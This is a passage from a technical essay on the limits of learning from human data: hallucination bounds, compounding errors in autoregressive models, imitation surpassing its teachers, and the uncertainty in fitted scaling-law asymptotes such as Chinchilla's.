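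Another objection is that children learn a language, table manners and the rules of games largely from examples of what other people do. The theorem covers every possible learning method and contains no reason to exempt the brain, so if it showed that no learner could pick up human behaviour from examples, it would also show that children couldn't.

Evolution has probably given children a brain suited to the task, as a defender of the theorem might reply. But such a brain is an inductive bias, which makes learning feasible because human behaviour has the structure the brain expects. Evolution found this bias through a search with limited time and resources. Engineers might need a very long time to find one as good, but the theorem provides no evidence about how long.

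### Facts that appear once

A narrower result has held up better. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model will make false statements at a certain minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors. A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict a large body of text (pretraining) but not yet adjusted to answer questions helpfully (post-training).

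The result applies to calibrated models. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements to which it assigns a given probability appear in real text with about that probability.

Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other two are about two people the text mentions only once. Two of the ten statements give a fact that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. Alan Turing found that this rate is a good estimate of how often the next item in a sample will be new. About a fifth of the birthday statements in further text will therefore be about people missing from the training data. A calibrated base model imitates that text, so about a fifth of its birthday statements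 will also be about such people. It cannot work out their birthdays, and a guess is right about once in 365 times.

Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, and the theorem is only informative for large data sets. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the rate of false answers satisfies

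$$\text{error rate} \ge r - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The error rate is at least the singleton rate $r$ minus three corrections. The first shrinks as $W$, the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, grows. The second shrinks as the number of training examples $N$ grows. The third, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the first two corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gives false answers at least 18% of the time. The bound is nearly tight, because the same theorem provides a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about 20%.

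The theorem is a special case of a more general result relating how often a model writes false statements to how often it misjudges statements. Any base model can be used to judge statements by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate in this judging task, again with corrections for calibration and for the number of wrong answers. A calibrated learner therefore cannot avoid writing false birthdays if no learner can tell them from true ones.

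Base models tend to be calibrated because of how developers train them. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and the optimizer would tend to make that change. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training, which fits this account.

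The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule, and it is weak for facts that most texts repeat. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. When models do invent them, there must be another cause, such as limited capacity.

### What abstaining changes

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed table of answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, never makes a false statement. In the birthday example, a model could learn the dates it has seen and abstain when asked about anyone else, which would make its error rate zero. The theorem still holds because this model is badly calibrated. Real text gives a date in the 20% of cases where the model abstains, so $\delta$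 is 20 percentage points and cancels the singleton rate.

In practice, models often guess when they don't know the answer. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns a point one time in 365, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

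One proposal is to state a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If the instructions set a 90% confidence threshold for answering, a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right one earns 1, and abstaining earns 0. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above 90%.

Abstaining removes the false statements, but the model still can't supply the missing birthdays. Its accuracy over all the questions falls slightly, because it loses the occasional lucky guess. A search engine or a database would help more, because it provides the information that the training text lacked.

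Kalai and Vempala's framework also defines "hallucination" in an odd way. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework has no separate notion of truth, so a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents that the training text came from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct new theorem. So the bound is informative about birthdays and similar facts, but shouldn't be read as a limit on discovery.

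### Errors over a long output

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued that language models are doomed because they are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time and build on what they have already written. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the argument from his slides. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

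$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct with probability $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$, or about once in 23,000 attempts. With an error rate of 0.1%, the probability is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, but at 10,000 tokens it falls nearly as low as it was for the 1% rate at 1,000 tokens. Making errors ten times rarer only allows answers about ten times as long with the same chance of being correct.

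A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces posts in which LeCun grants that training can reduce $e$ but denies that it can eliminate the problem. Some evidence supports this premise. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers trained transformers to add or multiply long numbers. Despite major advances, none of the models generalized perfectly to numbers longer than those in training.

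It is less clear that writing one token at a time is to blame. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) presents the argument as a reason to consider energy-based models, which score a whole output at once. But people also speak one word at a time, and Kalai and Vempala point out that any probability distribution over documents can be written as next-token probabilities. A model with the right probabilities would make no more errors writing token by token than writing the whole document at once, although finding those probabilities may take too much computation.

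The formula's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong, but all the errors fall in a tenth of its answers, with 100 wrong tokens out of 1,000 in each. The other 90% of its answers are perfect, whereas the formula predicts that almost none would be. Errors probably do cluster to some extent, because a model that misunderstands a question gets much of the answer wrong, and one that has found the right approach may have little difficulty with the rest. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman.

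Fridman asked in reply whether a model might correct itself, which is the more important objection. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 10% chance of correcting the mistake at each token. The share of time it spends on the right track then levels off at $0.10/(0.01+0.10) \approx 91\%$, however long the output gets.

LeCun could answer that $e$ counts only tokens after which no correct answer is possible. This makes the formula easier to defend, but $e$ is then no longer the rate at which a model makes mistakes. If a model writes a wrong line of algebra, then "that can't be right" and a correct derivation, its response is still in the set of acceptable answers, so the wrong line doesn't count toward $e$. A model that constantly makes mistakes could therefore have an $e$ far below 0.1%.

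Chain of thought is evidence that extra tokens can help. If every token only added risk, a model that wrote out its reasoning would do worse than one that answered immediately. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* considers this a complete refutation. It does refute the idea that longer outputs are always less reliable. The small transformers that could track five objects only by writing down each arrangement are a clear example. But it doesn't show that a model can keep correcting itself through a very long task, because a model that overlooks a mistake may treat it as fact and build on it.

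An outside check can stop errors from accumulating. The model with an error rate of 1% per token has a 37% chance of writing a block of 100 tokens correctly. If a reliable checker examines each block before the next one begins, the model needs 2.7 attempts per block on average, or about 2,700 tokens for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens. Without checks along the way, it would have to write about 23 million. Programmers can often check code by running it, and software can check formal proofs, but nobody has a comparable checker for a business plan.

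If each step has an independent error rate $e$, the chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is $(1-e)^n$. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) concludes, it seems rightly, that this algebra is valid and that the open question is whether real systems with checkers behave as it assumes. If a model with recoverable errors fits their results better, the formula is a poor description of these systems. AI systems have been completing longer tasks, which is consistent with either rarer errors or better recovery from them.

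### Where these limits would fall

None of these arguments would put a limit near human level in particular. If the intractability theorem applied to human behaviour, machines would perform barely better than random choice, far below an ordinary adult. The limit on stating birthdays correctly depends on how often people write them down. A person who has never read a stranger's birthday can't state it either, and a language model has read far more than any person. The Decoder reports that even LeCun says language models have superhuman knowledge in text form.

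The compounding argument implies a limit on how long an output can get at a given rate of errors and repairs. People also make mistakes in long pieces of work, but they finish books because they reread and revise. A machine with the same rates as a person would have a human-level limit, but the formula doesn't require those rates to be equal.

Of these problems, only AI-by-Learning uses human behavior as its standard, and success means resembling people rather than performing well. A chess program that beat the world champion with moves no person would consider would get no credit for those moves. A learner that solved the problem perfectly would do only what people do, so learning from human examples could limit performance even where the learning is easy.

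## Whether learning from human output holds a model at human level

A model that imitated people perfectly would also imitate their mistakes. If the people who wrote its training data average 60% on a test, the model would average 60% too.

Pretraining is close to imitation. A language model's training score depends on how much probability it gives to each token a person wrote, so predicting a common false sentence improves the score as much as predicting an equally common true one.

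### The case for a cap

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known recent case that human data limits what AI can do. Both are known for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. They accept that imitation can make a system competent at many skills, but think imitation alone is unlikely to produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. They argue that most of the text that could still improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, and that this text doesn't contain theorems and technologies that haven't been discovered or invented yet.

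They illustrate this with history. A system that learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people who lived 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. They think a system that can't do the same becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already think.

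They also argue that human judges hold a system back, because a rater who scores an answer before anyone has tried it may underrate a good strategy. They propose basing rewards on consequences instead. For example, an expert could grade a cake recipe by reading it, or people could eat the cake and report how it tasted. Humans supply the reward in both cases, but only the expert's prejudgment limits what the system can discover.

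Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through trial and error with software that checks proofs.

Sutton goes further in a later interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). He says that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that nothing in their training defines the right thing to say. Patel replies that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess at how to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. He points to the models that had just won gold at the Olympiad. Sutton considers mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, while facts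 about the physical world have to come from experience. He grants that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge, but says that those who do get locked into it and eventually lose to methods that scale better.

Sutton's position in 2026 is milder in one respect. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a success and a failure of scaling, because they could absorb the whole internet but the internet is finite. He also says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, his co-founder at the new company Oak Lab, accepts any amount of pretraining but objects to models that stop learning once people start to use them.

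Sutton and Patel disagree less about the cap than they seem to. Both expect most future learning to come from experience, but they differ on whether a language model is a good place to begin. Silver and Sutton now both have a commercial interest in the answer. Fortune (2026) reports that Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Sovereign AI (2026), one of its investors, describes the aim as learning beyond the limits of human-generated data. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether a system that only imitates people must stay at their level.

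### A theorem about imitators

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the intuition behind the cap into a theorem. Suppose $k$ experts answer questions from the same pool, and each supplies an equal share of the answers to every question. A model with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent will learn the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs:

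$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't be larger than its largest member, so the model never beats the best expert. It usually does worse.

The theorem assumes that the model answers by drawing at random from the probabilities it has learned. Developers can easily change this with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. Before each draw, the software raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability towards the more likely answers.

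Suppose the experts answer a question correctly with probability 0.4 and give each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2. A faithful imitator is right 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, and the chance of a correct answer rises to

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.28} \approx 57\%$$

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely answer and is right every time, even though no expert is right more than 40% of the time. This is in effect a vote among the experts, which the correct answer wins because the wrong votes are split among three other answers.

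Now suppose that most experts share a misconception about another question. Only 25% give the right answer, 55% give the same wrong one, and 10% give each of the other two. The vote makes things worse:

| How the model answers | Scattered errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (faithful imitation) | 40% | 25% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 57% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% |

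Suppose a test has four questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct for every one on which most experts make the same mistake. Always choosing the most likely answer would raise the model's score from 37% to 80%. It would still miss the remaining 20%, and no temperature setting could correct those errors.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general result that, at every sufficiently low temperature, a model outperforms all the experts it learned from if and only if it also does so when it always chooses the most likely answer. They call outperforming all the experts "transcendence".

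### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The full collection holds about a billion games from 2023, but each model was trained only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The records included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

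The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels. At a temperature of 1, no model surpassed the players it had learned from. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature.

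Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game. By Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning from a position by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, few of them make any particular blunder, so lowering the temperature makes the model less likely to play it.

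Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the games of players rated up to 1500 than in those of players rated up to 1300, and varied most in those of players rated up to 1000. They suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player with random errors added. Most 1500 players presumably miss some of the same things. Another possible explanation is that 1500 was about as well as the models could play on any data, since they had only 50 million parameters and played blindfold.

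Both successes are also well within the human range. Lichess starts new players at a rating of 1500, and its best human players are rated more than 1,000 points higher. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert could not.

The older Maia chess networks show a similar effect, although their developers wanted them to play like humans rather than play well. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine networks, each to predict the moves of players in one rating band, from 1100 to 1900. According to the project's documentation, the networks play better than the players they learned from because each makes the typical move for its band, which leaves out individual players' lapses. Zhang and colleagues used three of the Maia networks as opponents to establish Stockfish's rating on Lichess.

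### Denoising, selection and generalization

Voting works only if errors differ from person to person. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call voting "skill denoising" and add two mechanisms that don't need errors to differ, "skill selection" and "skill generalization".

Selection works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each would score 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. But if each writes nine-tenths of their answers in their own field, nine out of ten answers about law come from the lawyer. A faithful imitator then gets $0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 84\%$ of the legal questions right, and likewise for cryptography. It therefore scores 84% on the mixed test, beating both experts without any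 change of temperature. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumed that every expert supplies an equal share of the answers to every question.

If the two experts wrote equally about both fields, the imitator would score 60%, the same as each of them. If each wrote mostly about the other's field, it would score 36%. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, the imitator can beat both only if, on average, the better expert on a question is also more likely to have written about it.

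Generalization applies to questions that none of the experts can answer. If one expert knows who John's mother is and another knows her profession, a model that learned from both might be able to name the profession of John's mother.

The researchers tested all three with a large network of facts. They took the structure of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could have seen the facts before. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about the people and places in the network. The researchers then trained a language model on the paragraphs and measured how many of the true facts it could complete.

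In the denoising test, each expert knew a random portion of the facts and made their own errors on the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right when it always chose the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own areas. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

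Generalization was much harder. Each test question combined two facts from different areas, so no expert knew both. A model trained on all 80,000 available examples that combined facts within a single area answered 34% correctly, against a baseline of 20%. Rewording the single facts in different ways raised this to 37%. When the model could first write down the name linking the two facts, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knew the fact needed for each step.

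These experiments show what is possible when the experimenters control who knows what, but nobody controls that in real text. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share the same misconceptions, so voting doesn't remove their errors. Selection fails on subjects where the least knowledgeable people write the most.

### An economist's model of imitation

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, by the economist Cunningham (2023), reached similar conclusions earlier from a different model. In this model, a question is a list of features, each $+1$ or $-1$. Its true answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight that nobody knows at first. People learn about the weights by observing some questions with their true answers, while the AI sees only what people write down.

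His example of interpolation has three weights. Suppose they are 5, 2 and 1. Anna has seen the question $(1, 1, 1)$, with the answer 8, and $(1, -1, 1)$, with the answer 4. She can work out from the difference that the second weight is 2, but she can't separate the first from the third. Ben has seen $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, -1)$, with the answers 8 and 6, so he knows that the third weight is 1 but can't separate the first from the second. Neither can be sure of the answer to $(1, -1, -1)$. A model trained on both their records can solve for all three weights and give the right answer, $5 - 2 - 1 = 2$.

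In the same model, imitation can also leave the AI worse than the people it imitates. If people write down only some of what they have observed, the AI has less information than they had and does worse on new questions. If Anna and Ben write down guesses about everything, the AI may learn an average of their beliefs and do worse than Anna on the questions she could answer perfectly, and worse than Ben on his.

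Cunningham adds two mechanisms that go beyond pooling what people know. One is a better prior, meaning better assumptions about which patterns to expect. Suppose a model's training text contains many astronomical observations with a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would. But if the prompt begins like an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most accurate continuation follows the hidden cycle. The model might therefore contain knowledge that an ordinary question doesn't bring out. Cunningham had no clear case of a language model doing this. There is an older precedent in simple statistics. Research going back to the 1950s found that linear regressions made better clinical judgments than experts when both used a small number of cues.

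The other mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can recognize a persuasive text or an attractive picture more easily than they can produce one. A model that has learned to predict their judgments can search many candidates for the one they would rate highest. In one study that Cunningham discusses, developers trained a model on human ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He is cautious about the comparison because the human summarizers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

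This complicates Silver and Sutton's argument about judges. A rater who can recognize a good answer but couldn't have written it can help train a system that writes better answers than the rater can. The limit on the system's performance then depends on what people can recognize. The argument applies fully only to answers whose merit nobody can see in advance.

Cunningham also distinguishes several meanings of "beating humans". An AI might have a smaller error than the typical person, than the average of everyone's answers, or than the best single person. The hardest standard is to beat the best human answer to every question. He considers the first three well within the reach of imitation, through less noise and combined expertise. The last would take interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 he found little evidence that any system had met it, partly because many tests treated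 human answers as the truth.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

Predicting text can be harder than writing it, because a writer has to produce only one continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all of them, for every kind of writer, without knowing what the writer knew. In *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a list in which each line contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer of the line "10403, 101, 103" only has to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that predicts the line from left to right has to factor 10403 to predict the rest. When the primes are large enough, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no known practical method can factor the product.

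Much ordinary text has this form to some degree. A scientific paper reports its results after its methods, so predicting the results means predicting the outcome of an experiment. This weakens Sutton's claim that language models learn only what people would say, because what people say often depends on what happened. He is right that the model gets this evidence second-hand and can't choose which experiments appear in its training text.

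The best possible score at prediction therefore requires ability far beyond human level, but training may not get close to that score. A model can lower its error on many other tokens long before it learns anything about factoring.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people and models at predicting the next token in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022). Participants read passages of web text, guessed one token at a time, and saw the right answer after each guess. Sixty people made about 18,500 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, then among the largest models, scored 49% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters did better than all but one of the participants. In a second experiment, designed to estimate the quality of people's probabilities, participants judged how much more likely one token was than another. They again did worse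 than small models.

The participants had little practice, although the seven who made more than 500 guesses scored no better than the rest. The models are old, but the comparison still bears on whether learning from human output caps a model at human level. Even the smallest model had passed people at predicting text, the task it was trained on, while it wrote and answered questions far worse than they did. A system can therefore pass human level at predicting text long before it reaches human level at using it.

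### Strong students of weak teachers

If imitation capped performance, a model trained on a weak teacher's answers should be no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model to represent a human supervisor and a large one to represent a future system more capable than its supervisors.

1. They trained the small model on a task with correct answers.
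2. The small model labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
3. They trained the large model on those labels.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels.

They measured how much of the gap between the small model and the large model trained on correct labels could be recovered by training the large model on the small model's labels instead. If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, then training on the small model's labels has recovered half the gap.

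In language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a teacher model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a GPT-4 model trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that favored the student's own confident answers over the teacher's raised this to nearly 80%. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. On chess puzzles, the recovery shrank as the difference between teacher and student grew.

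The likely explanation is that the large model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. The labels mainly indicated which of its abilities to use, and the teacher's scattered mistakes were harder to fit than the correct pattern. The result therefore shows that weak supervision can elicit abilities a model already has without necessarily holding them back, but the model had learned those abilities from text that people wrote. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the future case they had in mind is different, because some of the relevant abilities might never appear in human text.

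*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) later did without the teacher. It had a model label examples so that the labels were consistent and each could be predicted from the others, then trained the model on those labels. In tests of truthfulness, checking mathematical solutions and comparing chatbot answers, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from paid human workers. The method has the same restriction, since it can bring out only concepts that the model already represents clearly. But the results are further evidence that the accuracy of imperfect human labels is a poor guide to how well a pretrained model can ultimately perform.

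### What no text contains

Abreu and colleagues leave what they call skill discovery outside their framework. Voting and selection return answers that some person already gave, and generalization combines pieces that people wrote down separately. None of the three can produce an unmeasured digit of a physical constant, or the side effects of an untested drug, unless the answer follows from something already on record. When it doesn't, the model lacks the information, as with a birthday that never appears in its training text.

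Skills that people can't put into words are a second gap. In the conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton points out that nobody teaches a child by listing how each muscle should twitch. Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's exact movements for the word "Paris", a different sound would probably come out, because his mouth is a different shape. Elite athletes sometimes have private names for what they do, or no name at all. Video captures part of what they do, but not the forces or corrections they feel.

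Developers can generate additional training data with software, which Sutton calls a big mistake. He argues that a simulation is tiny compared with the world and will be wrong in places. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, counters that several newer self-driving car companies trained mainly in simulation. Javed answers that their engineers had to compare the simulation with real roads and correct it repeatedly, so the method works only where people can supply that expertise. Sutton and Javed's objection is weaker for mathematics and for games such as Go, where a program can check a proof or score a position without an engineer knowing the answer.

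These gaps limit what a model can learn from text, but they don't hold it to the level of an individual person. A person who had only the written record would lack the same measurements and would have to make them. People do have an advantage in skills learned through the body, and a model trained only on text could remain worse at these than an ordinary adult, however much text it was trained on.

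## Limits fitted to pretraining curves

Missing measurements and unspoken skills limit what any model can learn from text. Researchers have also tried to estimate how closely models can approach perfect prediction of the text they have. They train many small models, fit a curve to the prediction errors, and estimate the asymptote, which is the error the curve approaches as training is scaled up. The asymptote depends heavily on the training recipe, so it is not a direct measurement of a limit.

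### The Chinchilla law

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats per token, and one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30.

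The best-known curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final losses with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The terms correspond to Bottou and Bousquet's parts of the error. $E$ is the irreducible error, the loss of a perfect predictor, the second term is the approximation error of a network with $N$ parameters, and the third combines the effects of finite data and a limited number of training steps. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches $E$.

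Hoffmann and colleagues mainly studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. They concluded that the two should grow in about equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and the same compute budget.

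The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla itself, the two shrinking terms are

$$\frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 0.25$$

By this fit, Chinchilla was about 0.25 nats per token above the floor.

### How uncertain the floor is

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the same formula. Their curve matched the points much better and had a higher floor. One of the original paper's lead authors then explained that the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. The team had also rounded the data exponent in the paper from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the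 data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

| Constants | Floor $E$ | Parameter term | Data term | Chinchilla's distance to the floor | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The two fits give almost the same loss for Chinchilla but different estimates of how much of it training with more resources could remove. Rounding explains little of this difference, since the unrounded original constants still give a distance of 0.23. Halving both shrinking terms would take about 90 times the compute with the published constants and about 50 times with the refitted ones.

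The refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03, so two standard errors either way give a range from about 1.76 to 1.88. Even this may be too narrow, because other curves can fit the same data about equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched for such curves in four real sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data. It kept every curve that fitted at least as well as the one the usual procedure returns, then extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, as the usual procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

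*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' full set of runs well, but that its predictions for runs left out of the fit get worse as the gap in compute between them and the fitted runs grows.

The advice about dividing compute has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it after varying the original analysis in several ways, and Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla's developers chose. That advice depends mostly on the slope of the curve within the range of the data, while the floor depends on how the curve behaves beyond that range.

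### What the floor includes

Hoffmann and colleagues identify $E$ with the entropy of natural text, the randomness that remains in the next token after accounting for everything the earlier tokens reveal about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it this way. But this is correct only if every flaw in the training recipe shrinks as $N$ and $D$ grow. If an optimizer leaves models of every size 0.05 nats worse than they could be, the fit adds that 0.05 to $E$, and nobody can tell from the curve that a better optimizer would remove it.

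The floor $E$ depends on context length. The perfect predictor in Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation is given only a limited number of earlier tokens, so a model that could use a whole book as context might get below $E$. The floor also depends on the mixture of texts, because some kinds are much more predictable than others. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub and 0.68 on Books3, a collection of books.

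Even a precise floor would be a poor measure of ability, because the loss averages over all tokens, and most of them are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step of an argument, and a model raises the probability it gives the correct token there from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only $\ln(90)/1000 \approx 0.0045$ nats, about 3% of Chinchilla's distance to the refitted floor, and it could get the same reduction by learning how a few websites format their dates.

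A small difference in loss can go with a large difference in test scores, as it did for Chinchilla and Gopher. According to the formula, Gopher's loss should have been only 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher than Chinchilla's, depending on whose constants are used. But Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions, over seven points more than Gopher. Measuring human loss wouldn't help to place the floor relative to human ability either, since people are worse at predicting tokens than small models that write far worse than people do.

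### Getting below a fitted asymptote

If a fitted asymptote is a property of the training recipe, a better recipe should reach a loss below it with the same data. The experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) allows this comparison. It limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, put no limit on compute, and measured the loss on text kept out of training.

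Their standard recipe followed the common practice of training on the data several times and making the model larger. Both steps eventually caused overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't carry over to new text. A model with 300 million parameters improved at first, then got worse with further passes. One with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes for each size. The best loss with 200 million training tokens was 3.75, which could have been mistaken for the lowest loss possible with that much data.

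Kim and colleagues then increased the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorization. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best values turned out to be 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest. With this change, larger models were consistently better. The losses at four sizes fitted the curve

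$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43, and by this formula the model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within 0.04 of it.

An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43, so 3.43 is not the limit of what transformers can learn from these tokens. To build an ensemble, the researchers train several models separately, with different random starting points and the data in different orders, and average their scores for each possible next token. As more of these models are added, the loss approaches 3.34.

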